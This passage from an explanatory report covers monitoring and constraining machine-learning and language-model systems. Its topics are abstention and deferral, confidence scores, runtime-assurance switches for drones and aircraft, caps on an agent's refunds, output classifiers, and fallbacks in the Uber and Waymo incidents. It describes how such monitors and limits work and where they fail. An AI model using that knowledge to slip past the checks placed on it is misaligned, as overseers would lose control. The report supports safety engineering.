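The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. If the bank launches a new mortgage and gets many complaints about it, the new letters no longer come from the same source as the 99 calibration letters, and the 90% may not hold. The guarantee is also only an average over all letters. If 90% of the letters come from native speakers and their sets are right 93% of the time, the sets for everyone else can be right only 63% of the time while the overall figure is still 90%.

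Equalising that figure across groups can make outcomes less equal when people act on the sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found experimentally that showing people prediction sets could lead to unequal outcomes between groups. Making the sets right equally often for every group increased the inequality, while making them equally large for each group reduced it.

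### When abstention helps some groups more than others

Ordinary abstention by confidence has a similar problem. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested it on five datasets in which models tend to rely on a shortcut. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment.

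Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the gains were uneven. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75%. In the second-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

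This happens because the worst groups contain many confident errors. A model that relies on a shortcut is confident whenever the shortcut gives a clear signal, even a misleading one. Raising the confidence threshold therefore removes low-confidence answers, some of them correct, and keeps the confident errors.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they trained the model to be about equally accurate on all of them. Only the provider can do this, because it requires retraining the model and knowing each training example's group. An operator with enough labelled cases can draw a separate risk-coverage curve for each group and decline to use the model for groups where error on the answered cases rises as the model abstains more.

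The score used to decide when to abstain also affects how evenly a model answers across groups. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) show this in *The Margin Knows the Background* for models that classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. Using pictures of birds against land or water, they compared the best description's score alone with its lead over the runner-up. Each of three models was set to answer about 80% of the pictures. When they used the lead, coverage of the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. When they used the best score alone, the gap was only 4 to 6 points, but overall error was about 2 points higher.

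On a second dataset, of everyday objects in six kinds of setting, using the best score alone raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that neither score is better everywhere. They also point out that adding random noise to a score evens out coverage between groups but causes more errors. A fairer score is therefore useful only if it evens out coverage with fewer errors than adding noise would.

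Abstention rates often differ between groups, but they do not have to. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines models of schoolchildren's learning that abstain on about 20% of cases. The rate was 19% to 22% across recorded genders, but 15% to 18% for the younger year groups and 22% to 29% for the older ones. Abstention can also make fairness easier to achieve. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a classifier that has to decide every case cannot always meet certain fairness criteria. It also cites later methods that balance abstention across groups.

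Abstention can also put an operator at legal risk. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) consider a lender in the United Kingdom whose model is less certain about applicants from groups with thin credit histories. If the lender withholds uncertain predictions, those applicants go to slower manual review more often than others who are just as creditworthy. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this may be unlawful discrimination, and that showing the prediction with a warning is easier to defend. The warning may not lead to better decisions, because people often follow a model's advice even when it is wrong.

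### Deferring chest X-rays to clinicians

Researchers call abstention "deferral" when the fallback is a human expert, and a system can learn which cases to defer. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this on stored chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The benchmark experiment shows how such systems select cases, but not whether patients would benefit.

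The simplest method, selective prediction, defers a scan when the classifier's highest probability is low. A second, Compare Confidence, adds a model that predicts when the human expert will make mistakes and subtracts that model's confidence from the classifier's. The third, Realizable Surrogate, trains the classifier and the deferral score together. Pesenti and colleagues set each method to defer about 10% of the scans.

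Only 3.2% of the training scans showed a pneumothorax. The methods deferred far more than 10% of these rare cases: 48.3% with selective prediction, 46% with Compare Confidence and 38.1% with Realizable Surrogate. At the same rate, about 32 of 1,000 new scans would show a pneumothorax. Clinicians would see 12 to 16 of these among 100 deferred scans, and the model would handle the other 16 to 20 alone.

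Although many of the sick patients are sent to a clinician, the model still classifies the scans of at least half of them, and the hospital would need to know how many of those patients it misses. Accuracy over all 900 accepted scans would not show this, because a model that called every one of them healthy would still be about 98% accurate.

Deferral may also affect how well people judge the cases they receive. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred pictures of galaxies each. People who saw a set dominated by one class were less accurate on that class than people who saw a balanced mixture. Further analysis suggested that people doubted long runs of the same answer. The task required no expertise, so radiologists may be less easily misled.

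If the effect carries over, a hospital cannot assume that clinicians are as accurate on deferred scans as on their usual scans. Deferred scans are likely to be harder anyway. The cost of rejection in Chow's rule has to include clinicians' errors on these scans as well as their time.

### Confidence from a language model's answers

If the interface to a language model returns only text, the operator has to get a confidence score from the answers themselves. The bank could prompt the model to output a confidence between 0 and 100 along with the category. It could also run the same letter through the model several times and measure agreement, the share of answers that match the most common one.

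Suppose the bank asks the model five times and gets "fees" four times, with stated confidences of 90, 95, 85 and 90 out of 100. Agreement is 0.80, and the average stated confidence for "fees" is 0.90. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) also tested the average of the two, which here is 0.85.

The metric for each score was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The tests covered 17 tasks and three mid-sized open models that reason at length before answering.

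| Subject | Stated, 1 answer | Stated, 8 answers | Agreement, 8 answers | Combined, 2 answers | Combined, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Science and engineering | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Humanities | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The combined score worked better with two answers than either score alone did with eight, so the bank could get most of the benefit by asking twice. But the subject matters more than the method. On law questions, which are probably the closest of these tasks to a complaint letter, a single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.57, and the combined score reached only 0.68 with eight answers.

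Agreement among a model's repeated answers can be a poor sign of correctness, because the model may repeat the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models answered each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong on 52% of the questions. Where at least 80% of its answers agreed, it was still wrong on 48%, so abstaining below that level of agreement would have barely lowered the error rate. A threshold worked better for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, where the error rate fell from 42% to 28%.

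GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and these questions were hard for it, so the bank's error rates would differ. But three newer Claude models showed the same overconfidence in a smaller check. GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so agreement between two providers' models is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of this agreement came from the position of the options, and the bank could reduce that effect by shuffling its twelve categories each time it asks.

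The usefulness of stated confidence varies widely between models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models usually state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong, so a confidence threshold does little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.81. The paper advises against relying on stated confidence for abstention when the stakes are high.

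More capable models are not reliably better at giving their wrong answers lower confidence scores. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a pilot with 135 trials per model, reports an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-5, 0.87 for the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano, and 0.79 for GPT-4.1 mini, which was more accurate than nano. These differences are uncertain because GPT-5 made at most about eight errors. As models make fewer errors, operators need more labelled cases to test whether the confidence score catches those that remain.

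The score may also be missing. In a small comparison by Ding, the software could not read a stated confidence from 11 of 50 replies. The bank should treat such a reply as a rejection.

Confidence is harder to interpret for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. If each of ten steps had a 95% chance of success and errors were independent, the whole task would succeed about 60% of the time. But one bad step affects the next, so multiplying the steps' confidences can give the wrong probability of success for the task even if each is calibrated. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the task.

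Other tests on agents were more encouraging. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.58 to 0.94, depending on the model and the benchmark. On AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated everyday apps, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded at 80.5% of tasks. Discarding the 10% with the lowest confidence raised the success rate among the rest to 89.2%, close to the 89.4% that a perfect ranking would have given. In deployment, operators can only get this benefit if they have the score before the agent's actions take effect. If the agent has already sent a payment, for example, a low score can only prompt the operator to check for damage.

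## Checking outputs and limiting what they can cause

An operator can also check whether a model's answer is physically possible, or limit the damage the answer can do. Neither requires relying on the model's own confidence or knowing how the model works.

### Plausibility checks

An output assertion is a rule that every acceptable output must satisfy. The simplest ones apply to a single output. Suppose a runway is 45 metres wide and an aircraft's camera records 40 pixels per degree of view. From three nautical miles away, the near end of the runway should be about 19 pixels wide. If the runway detector draws a rectangle 200 pixels wide, the aircraft would have to be only about 500 metres away. Satellite navigation shows that it is still three nautical miles away, so the monitor rejects the rectangle.

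Other assertions compare successive outputs. An aircraft that flies at 70 metres a second and takes ten pictures a second moves 7 metres between pictures. From 2,000 metres away, the runway should look only about 0.4% larger in the next picture. If the rectangle doubles in size, or vanishes for one picture and then returns, at least one of the outputs is wrong.

Real objects sometimes disappear from view, as when a pedestrian walks behind a van. A car's monitor might therefore treat a pedestrian as still present for a second or two after they disappear, but the car will then sometimes slow down for people who have already left the road.

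A detector that mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway in every picture can pass both kinds of check. The airline can catch this error by comparing the camera's position estimate with satellite navigation. If the two disagree, one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence if both tend to fail together. In *TIGARS*, a project on self-driving vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) warn engineers not to assume that failures are independent.

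For a few tasks, a simple program can check that an output is correct as well as plausible. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of sorting a list with a fast program that is too complicated to verify. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. It then checks that the items are in order, which takes 999 comparisons for a list of 1,000. If the check fails or the program takes too long, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct no matter how the fast program works.

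The runway detector has no equivalent check, because confirming that its rectangle is correct requires finding the runway. For physical systems, Sha proposes a different test, which allows a command of unknown correctness as long as the system can still recover from the resulting state.

### The Simplex architecture, step by step

This test is the basis of the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple one. Aviation engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built a version for drones that works roughly as follows:

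1. The complex controller flies the drone. It may be a neural network or a product from another company, and nobody has to verify it.
2. At fixed intervals, a switch reads the drone's position and speed.
3. The switch calculates whether the drone could leave the safe region before the simple controller had time to prevent it.
4. If so, the simple controller takes over. Engineers have verified in advance that it keeps the drone inside the region.
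5. Once the drone is well inside the region, the switch returns control to the complex controller.

The boundary for returning control is further inside the safe region than the boundary for taking it away, because with a single boundary the drone could switch between controllers many times a second.

Desai and colleagues first flew the complex controllers without protection. The open-source PX4 autopilot overshot its turns at high speed, and some of its paths hit obstacles. A learned controller sometimes strayed dangerously from a figure-of-eight course. Both controllers worked for most of the flight, so using only the slower, simple controller would have sacrificed much of their performance. When the drones could switch to the simple controller, they stayed safe in simulations and real flights. The tests assumed fixed obstacles at known positions, no wind and accurate position estimates.

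The Boeing 777 uses a similar idea in conventional software. According to Sha, its normal flight controller is sophisticated and new to that aircraft, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary one can stabilise.

### When the switch has to act

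A car needs a certain distance to stop:

distance = v · t + v² ÷ (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and 40 metres while braking. The switch must therefore trigger at least 50 metres before an obstacle.

| Situation | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Switch must act by |
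|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 0.5 s delay, braking at 5 m/s² | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| Delay of 1 s | 20 m | 40 m | 60 m |
| Slippery road, braking at 3 m/s² | 10 m | 67 m | 77 m |
| Speed of 30 m/s | 15 m | 90 m | 105 m |

The operator also has to allow for imperfect measurements. If the switch reads the sensors every 0.1 seconds, the car may travel another 2 metres before the next reading. If the distance sensor can also be off by 3 metres, the two allowances together raise the 50 metres to 55. None of these numbers depends on the neural network that drives the car, so the same limit works for any model.

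*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler et al., 2023) shows that a popular way to design the switch is unsafe. The switch simulates the complex controller for a short time and hands control to the simple controller only if the simulation predicts a violation. If the simulation covers one second and the obstacle is 45 metres away, the car travels 20 metres without hitting anything, so the complex controller stays in charge even though the brakes can no longer stop the car in time. The switch should instead simulate the simple controller and hand over control while that controller can still prevent a violation.

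That rule is safe but can be too cautious. At 49 metres, the complex controller may be about to change lanes, and braking would interrupt a safe manoeuvre. Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which learns a strategy by trial and error, to search for less restrictive switching rules. In most of their simulated scenarios, the new rules let the untrusted controller run significantly more of the time than existing methods did.

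### An aircraft that taxis with a bad network

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an early demonstration of this approach with a neural network. The goal was to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway without stopping it unnecessarily. The demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, whose network does the same job as TaxiNet.

Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline by other means. One used satellite navigation, another looked for the painted line with conventional image processing, and a third added up accelerations from inertial sensors. The system used whichever estimate was most reliable at that moment. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the training data, but the system used its result only to help decide when to resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

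The monitors could trigger two responses. "Slow" shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, while "halt" stopped the aircraft. The choice depended on where the aircraft was and where it would come to rest. Engineers used formal specifications to generate the software that selected the monitor and the response, along with a proof that the software met those specifications.

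To test the system, Cofer's team deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images for a version they ran at 4 pm and only afternoon images for one they ran at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These were individual runs, so they do not give a failure rate.

Cofer also warns that the monitors and the backup may not be any easier to verify than the network. The monitors have the advantage of needing less precision, because they only have to determine whether the aircraft is nearing the edge, while the network has to keep it close to the centreline.

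### Standards and later flight tests

The demonstration followed the first version of an industry standard for run-time assurance, published in 2017. The next edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), explicitly allows for components whose source code is unavailable. It is also meant to let engineers upgrade the complex component with fewer changes to the aircraft's approval. This is possible because a limit on the aircraft's behaviour stays valid when the provider ships a new model, although the new model may reach the limit more often.

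*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains that engineers list the conditions in which the complex component is meant to work, such as a range of speeds. The main requirement is that each condition has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, engineers must build it or prohibit using the component in that condition. The monitor, switch and recovery function must also meet the level of assurance that the complex component would otherwise have needed.

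Researchers have since tested run-time assurance in more demanding conditions. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes simulations in which a neural network flew the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The safety system prevented violations after the researchers tuned it. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) reports tests of a network on real quadrotor drones. The network could continue its task despite disturbances, but the safety system needed minor improvements to keep the drones safe in every scenario.

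In September 2024, the real X-62 flew with such a system. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used gradual blending instead of an abrupt switch. In simplified form:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command

The pilot has full control at λ = 0, and the backup has full control at λ = 1. The system repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. As the simulated turn comes closer to breaking a limit, λ rises.

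The aircraft completed all 14 test points over five flights. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. In another, the system capped the commanded acceleration at 4 g, but the measured acceleration exceeded this by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took time to respond. An operator who must keep the measured acceleration below 4 g should therefore set the command cap slightly lower.

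In these tests, the system supervised a human pilot who was deliberately trying to break the limits. The tests are good evidence that the system can restrain bad commands, but they do not show how often it would interrupt a neural network.

### Monitoring safety instead of unfamiliarity

The braking rule reacts to danger whether or not the camera image is familiar. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring for danger more generally, because unfamiliar inputs often do no harm. In one simulation, a small network balanced a pole on a moving cart. Changes to gravity and to the pole's length and mass produced movements unlike those in training, but the network still kept the pole up in many cases.

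Their monitor predicts a safety margin:

ρ = smallest distance to an obstacle over the next five steps − required distance

In a test with a small simulated racing car, the car had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the hallway walls. If the monitor predicts that the car will come within 0.55 metres of a wall, the margin is 0.25 metres. The prediction may be too optimistic, so the monitor raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than an allowance based on past prediction errors. If the allowance were 0.30 metres, the monitor would raise an alarm in this example.

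The monitor sets the allowance by adaptive conformal prediction, a version of conformal prediction that does not require new cases to resemble old ones. It adjusts the miss rate it allows for after every step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

The target miss rate, δ, was 10%, and γ was 0.005. The value of eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which makes the allowance larger, and each step without a miss raises δₜ by 0.0005. Nine steps without a miss therefore offset one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 10%.

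Larger allowances cause more false alarms. To limit these, the monitor saves cases where its predictions were poor, and Lin and colleagues retrain the predictor on them. Each cell in the table gives recall, the share of violations the monitor predicted, then precision, the share of alarms that were justified.

| Condition | Prediction alone | With allowance | With allowance and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
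| Five of 21 laser beams missing | 48%, 100% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Strong noise in the laser data | 79%, 97% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Five other cars on a race track | 82%, 71% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

The retrained predictor does best, but retraining requires data from the new condition. If a car lost five laser beams for the first time, the monitor would miss 44% of violations (middle column). The long-run guarantee on prediction errors therefore does not ensure that the monitor catches most dangerous moments.

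Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has the exact positions of the car and every obstacle. An operator whose only information about obstacles comes from the black-box model cannot assume this.

### Limits on doses, money and permissions

The same approach works outside vehicles. Sha describes a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, and the drug can be lethal, yet the pump as a whole has to be safe. If the pump delivers at most 1 milligram every ten minutes, for instance, the patient cannot receive more than 6 milligrams an hour, however often they press the button. The same cap would work if a model requested the doses.

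Several common limits work in this way, and each leaves some harm possible:

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limit | Amount of a drug per hour | The wrong drug, too low a dose, or an unusually sensitive patient |
| Price band | Loss on each item sold | Many sales at a bad price within the band |
| Transaction cap | Size of each payment | Many small payments, or payments to the wrong person |
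| Rate limit | Number of actions in a period | The harm each action does |
| Read-only permission | Changes to records | Leaks of private data, or bad advice based on it |
| Required approval | Actions that nobody has approved | Bad actions that a person approves |

Limits are often more useful in combination. Suppose a bank uses a language-model agent to refund wrongly charged fees. A cap of £200 per refund does not limit the total loss, because the agent could make any number of refunds. If the bank also allows at most 20 refunds a day, the agent can lose no more than £4,000 a day. With ten copies of the agent, the possible loss rises to £40,000 a day unless they share the 20-refund limit.

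The reference point for a limit also matters. Suppose a shop lets a model set prices up to 20% below yesterday's price. The model could cut the price by 20% every day without violating the rule, and after five days the price would be about a third of the original. The shop can prevent this with a fixed minimum, such as the item's cost.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes the autonomy of AI agents partly in terms of action scope, commitment authority and override structure. For the refund agent, these might mean which accounts it can access, how much it can pay without approval, and who can stop it. The framework is conceptual, so it does not show how well any particular limit works.

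Dai and colleagues also point out that a prompt cannot enforce a constraint. Instructing the agent to refund at most £200 only makes larger refunds less likely. To guarantee the limit, the bank has to program its payment system to refuse refunds above £200, and then pay staff to handle the legitimate ones.

### Classifiers that check a language model's answers

The harm in a piece of text is harder to measure than the amount of a payment, which software can compare with a cap. Developers therefore train a second model, called an output classifier, to score the text for harm and block answers that score too high. Its drawbacks include wrongly refused requests and extra computing.

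Anthropic's weapons filters include an output classifier. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that the input and output filters together added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. For a service with a million requests a day, the 0.38-point rise in refusals mentioned earlier would mean about 3,800 more each day. Most of the refused requests would presumably be harmless, since few users ask about weapons.

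Anthropic's 2026 paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a new system that refused only 0.05% of real requests, or about 500 in a million, and needed a fortieth of the computing of Anthropic's baseline classifier. Much of that saving comes from screening every conversation with a classifier that needs little computing and sending only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more.

An operator who can reach the model only through an interface cannot copy all of this, because part of the new system reads the model's internal activity. The operator can still run a small classifier on finished answers and send doubtful answers to a larger classifier, but users then have to wait for the check. The published refusal rates apply only to Anthropic's own traffic and to a narrow range of harmful content. A bank that wants to block incorrect financial advice would have to train a different classifier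 and measure its errors.

### Harms that no simple check can measure

A limit on outputs can prevent a harm only if the operator can define that harm using quantities a simple check can measure. For example, a collision depends on distance and speed, and a financial loss depends on an amount of money.

Even some physical harms are difficult to express in this way. Dai and colleagues mention a Waymo recall, disclosed by a US regulator in December 2025, over software that could cause self-driving cars to pass stopped school buses. A car can do this without coming close to any obstacle, so a check on braking distance would not prevent it. A monitor would need to recognise a school bus and determine that it had stopped for children, which is a difficult perception task.

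There is usually no safe range of outputs for a medical diagnosis. A system that screens for eye disease routinely answers both "disease" and "no disease". Answering "no disease" is harmful if the patient has the disease, but that is what the system is supposed to find out. A hospital can reject answers that contradict the patient's records, but most wrong diagnoses are plausible enough to pass that check.

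The hospital can still limit what the model's answer is used to decide. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the model misses five of them. If the hospital sends patients home when the model finds no disease, those five go untreated. If the model only decides the order in which a clinician reads all the photographs, the five wait longer, but the clinician still reads theirs. This avoids the most serious harm from the model's errors but saves the clinician little work.

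Credit scores have a similar problem. If a model gives an applicant 580 out of 1,000 when an accurate score would be 700, both numbers pass a range check. The lender can limit its loss on each automatic loan by capping the amount at £5,000. The cap doesn't help a reliable applicant whom the model wrongly rejects, and the lender may never discover the mistake because it cannot observe whether that person would have repaid.

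To protect such applicants, the lender can let the model approve small loans but not refuse any. If the model would have refused 300 of 1,000 applications, staff have to review those 300. The review helps only if staff are willing to disagree with the score.

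## Fallbacks and human takeover

When a monitor rejects a case, the fallback takes over, and a bad one can do more harm than the error the monitor caught.

### Four kinds of fallback

Stopping is usually the easiest fallback to build because it doesn't require a correct answer from anyone. For example, the bank's program leaves a letter unsorted, or a robotaxi brakes and waits.

A system can also hold the last valid value, as the airline's does when it briefly relies on the last good position. The aircraft keeps moving, so the software has to project that position forward at the last known speed. Any acceleration a that the software doesn't know about causes an error that grows with the time t:

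error = ½ · a · t²

An unknown acceleration of 1 m/s² causes an error of half a metre after one second and 12.5 metres after five. If the landing can tolerate an error of 2 metres, the held value is usable for only two seconds, and another fallback has to be ready by then.

A simpler model may give a less precise answer that is still useful. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a network unsure whether it has detected a car or a truck could report "vehicle". They also mention backup sensors, and high-resolution sensors that use too much power or time to run continuously. But they find that a simple controller without machine learning is hard to design when the main system relies on vision. Such systems therefore tend to fall back on emergency braking or a human driver.

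Human takeover can involve two different jobs. A test driver watches the road and has to take over within seconds, so the main limit is the driver's attention. A bank clerk or a remote assistant answers cases from a queue, where the main limit is time.

### When stopping is safe

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can stop without causing harm, and fail-operational if it has to keep working after a fault. The letter sorter is fail-safe for a few days, until the bank's deadline for answering complaints gets close. An aircraft on approach has to be fail-operational.

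Whether it is safe for a car to stop depends on where it stops. Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu halted in the Chinese city of Wuhan because of what police called a system malfunction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026), some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports of people trapped for nearly two hours.

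Pulling over would have been safer, but the car first has to find the side of the road, which may require the same perception software that the monitor has just rejected. An operator that wants this fallback needs a second way to find a stopping place, such as a stored map combined with a simple obstacle sensor.

### The time budget

A fallback works only if it finishes before the harm occurs:

detection time + switching time + recovery time < time until harm

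An aircraft flying at 70 metres a second takes about 79 seconds to cover three nautical miles, but only about two seconds to cover the last 150 metres of the landing cone. Suppose the monitor needs half a second to detect a bad output, the warning takes another half second, and the crew needs seven seconds to take control and correct the path. The aircraft flies 560 metres in those eight seconds, so the crew can't serve as the fallback closer to the runway than that unless they are already flying the aircraft.

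More careful detection uses up some of this budget. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, waiting for five bad pictures instead of one prevents some false alarms but delays the alarm by 0.4 seconds, or 28 metres of travel.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a Volvo with the company's automated driving system, hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The table is based on the NTSB's investigation, and the end of the delay is calculated from the delay's length.

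| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system first detects the pedestrian |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent and delays emergency braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

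The car was more than 100 metres away when it first detected the pedestrian. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Under those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, so this car could have waited about three seconds before braking and still stopped in time.

The software used up that time trying to identify the pedestrian, classifying her as a vehicle and at other moments as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and it never predicted that path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, braking could not have reached the permitted maximum, which takes 1.4 seconds to build up to.

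The one-second delay, which Uber called action suppression, gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take control. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. If a collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

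### Why people make unreliable fallbacks

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It identified her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

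Visual Expert, a site on human factors, finds this division surprising. The criticism seems fair, because the NTSB itself described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system that nearly always works. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had already found that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within about half an hour. Uber still removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely reviewed operators' behavior, though it had cameras in the cabin. After the crash, it restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

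A clerk who answers cases from a queue doesn't have to notice the problem, but may still rely too heavily on the model, as in the lending example from Sargeant and colleagues. Suppose the bank's model is wrong on 600 of the 1,500 letters it defers in a day, and the clerks see its suggested category. If they accept half of the wrong suggestions, 300 errors get past the step meant to catch them. Hiding the suggestion would avoid this but might slow the clerks down. The bank can measure the effect by mixing in letters whose categories it knows. Even with the suggestion hidden, the mix of deferred cases could mislead the clerks, as in the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues.

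Frequent false alarms cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding. Suppose a driver gets 20 alarms a shift and one alarm in 500 is real. The driver then goes 25 shifts, on average, between real hazards, and can ignore every alarm in between without harm. Uber's approach avoided this fatigue by giving no alert at the start of an emergency, but the operator then had to notice the hazard unaided.

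### 125 hours of review a day

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 letters a day, the model defers 15% of them, and a clerk needs five minutes for each:

10,000 × 0.15 × 5 minutes = 7,500 minutes = 125 hours

If a clerk can do six hours of careful review in a day, the bank needs 21 clerks. Each extra percentage point of deferral adds 100 letters, or more than eight hours of work.

The daily total also doesn't show the backlog that can form when deferrals bunch together. Suppose the letters arrive evenly over ten hours and 15 clerks are reviewing at any time. The model defers 150 letters an hour, and the clerks can handle 180. Then a printing fault makes one hour's letters hard to read, and the deferral rate jumps to 60%. The clerks receive 600 letters in that hour and finish 180, leaving a backlog of 420. When deferrals return to their normal rate, the clerks have spare capacity for only 30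 letters an hour, so they need another 14 working hours to clear the backlog.

The bank can usually let the letters wait. A car stopped at an intersection has much less time.

### When a whole fleet falls back at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the reply before crossing. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) described videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

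In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours of the outage. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, and the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stayed at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day in most areas.

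Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, puts the retrievals at 63 or more, which fits Waymo's percentage. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

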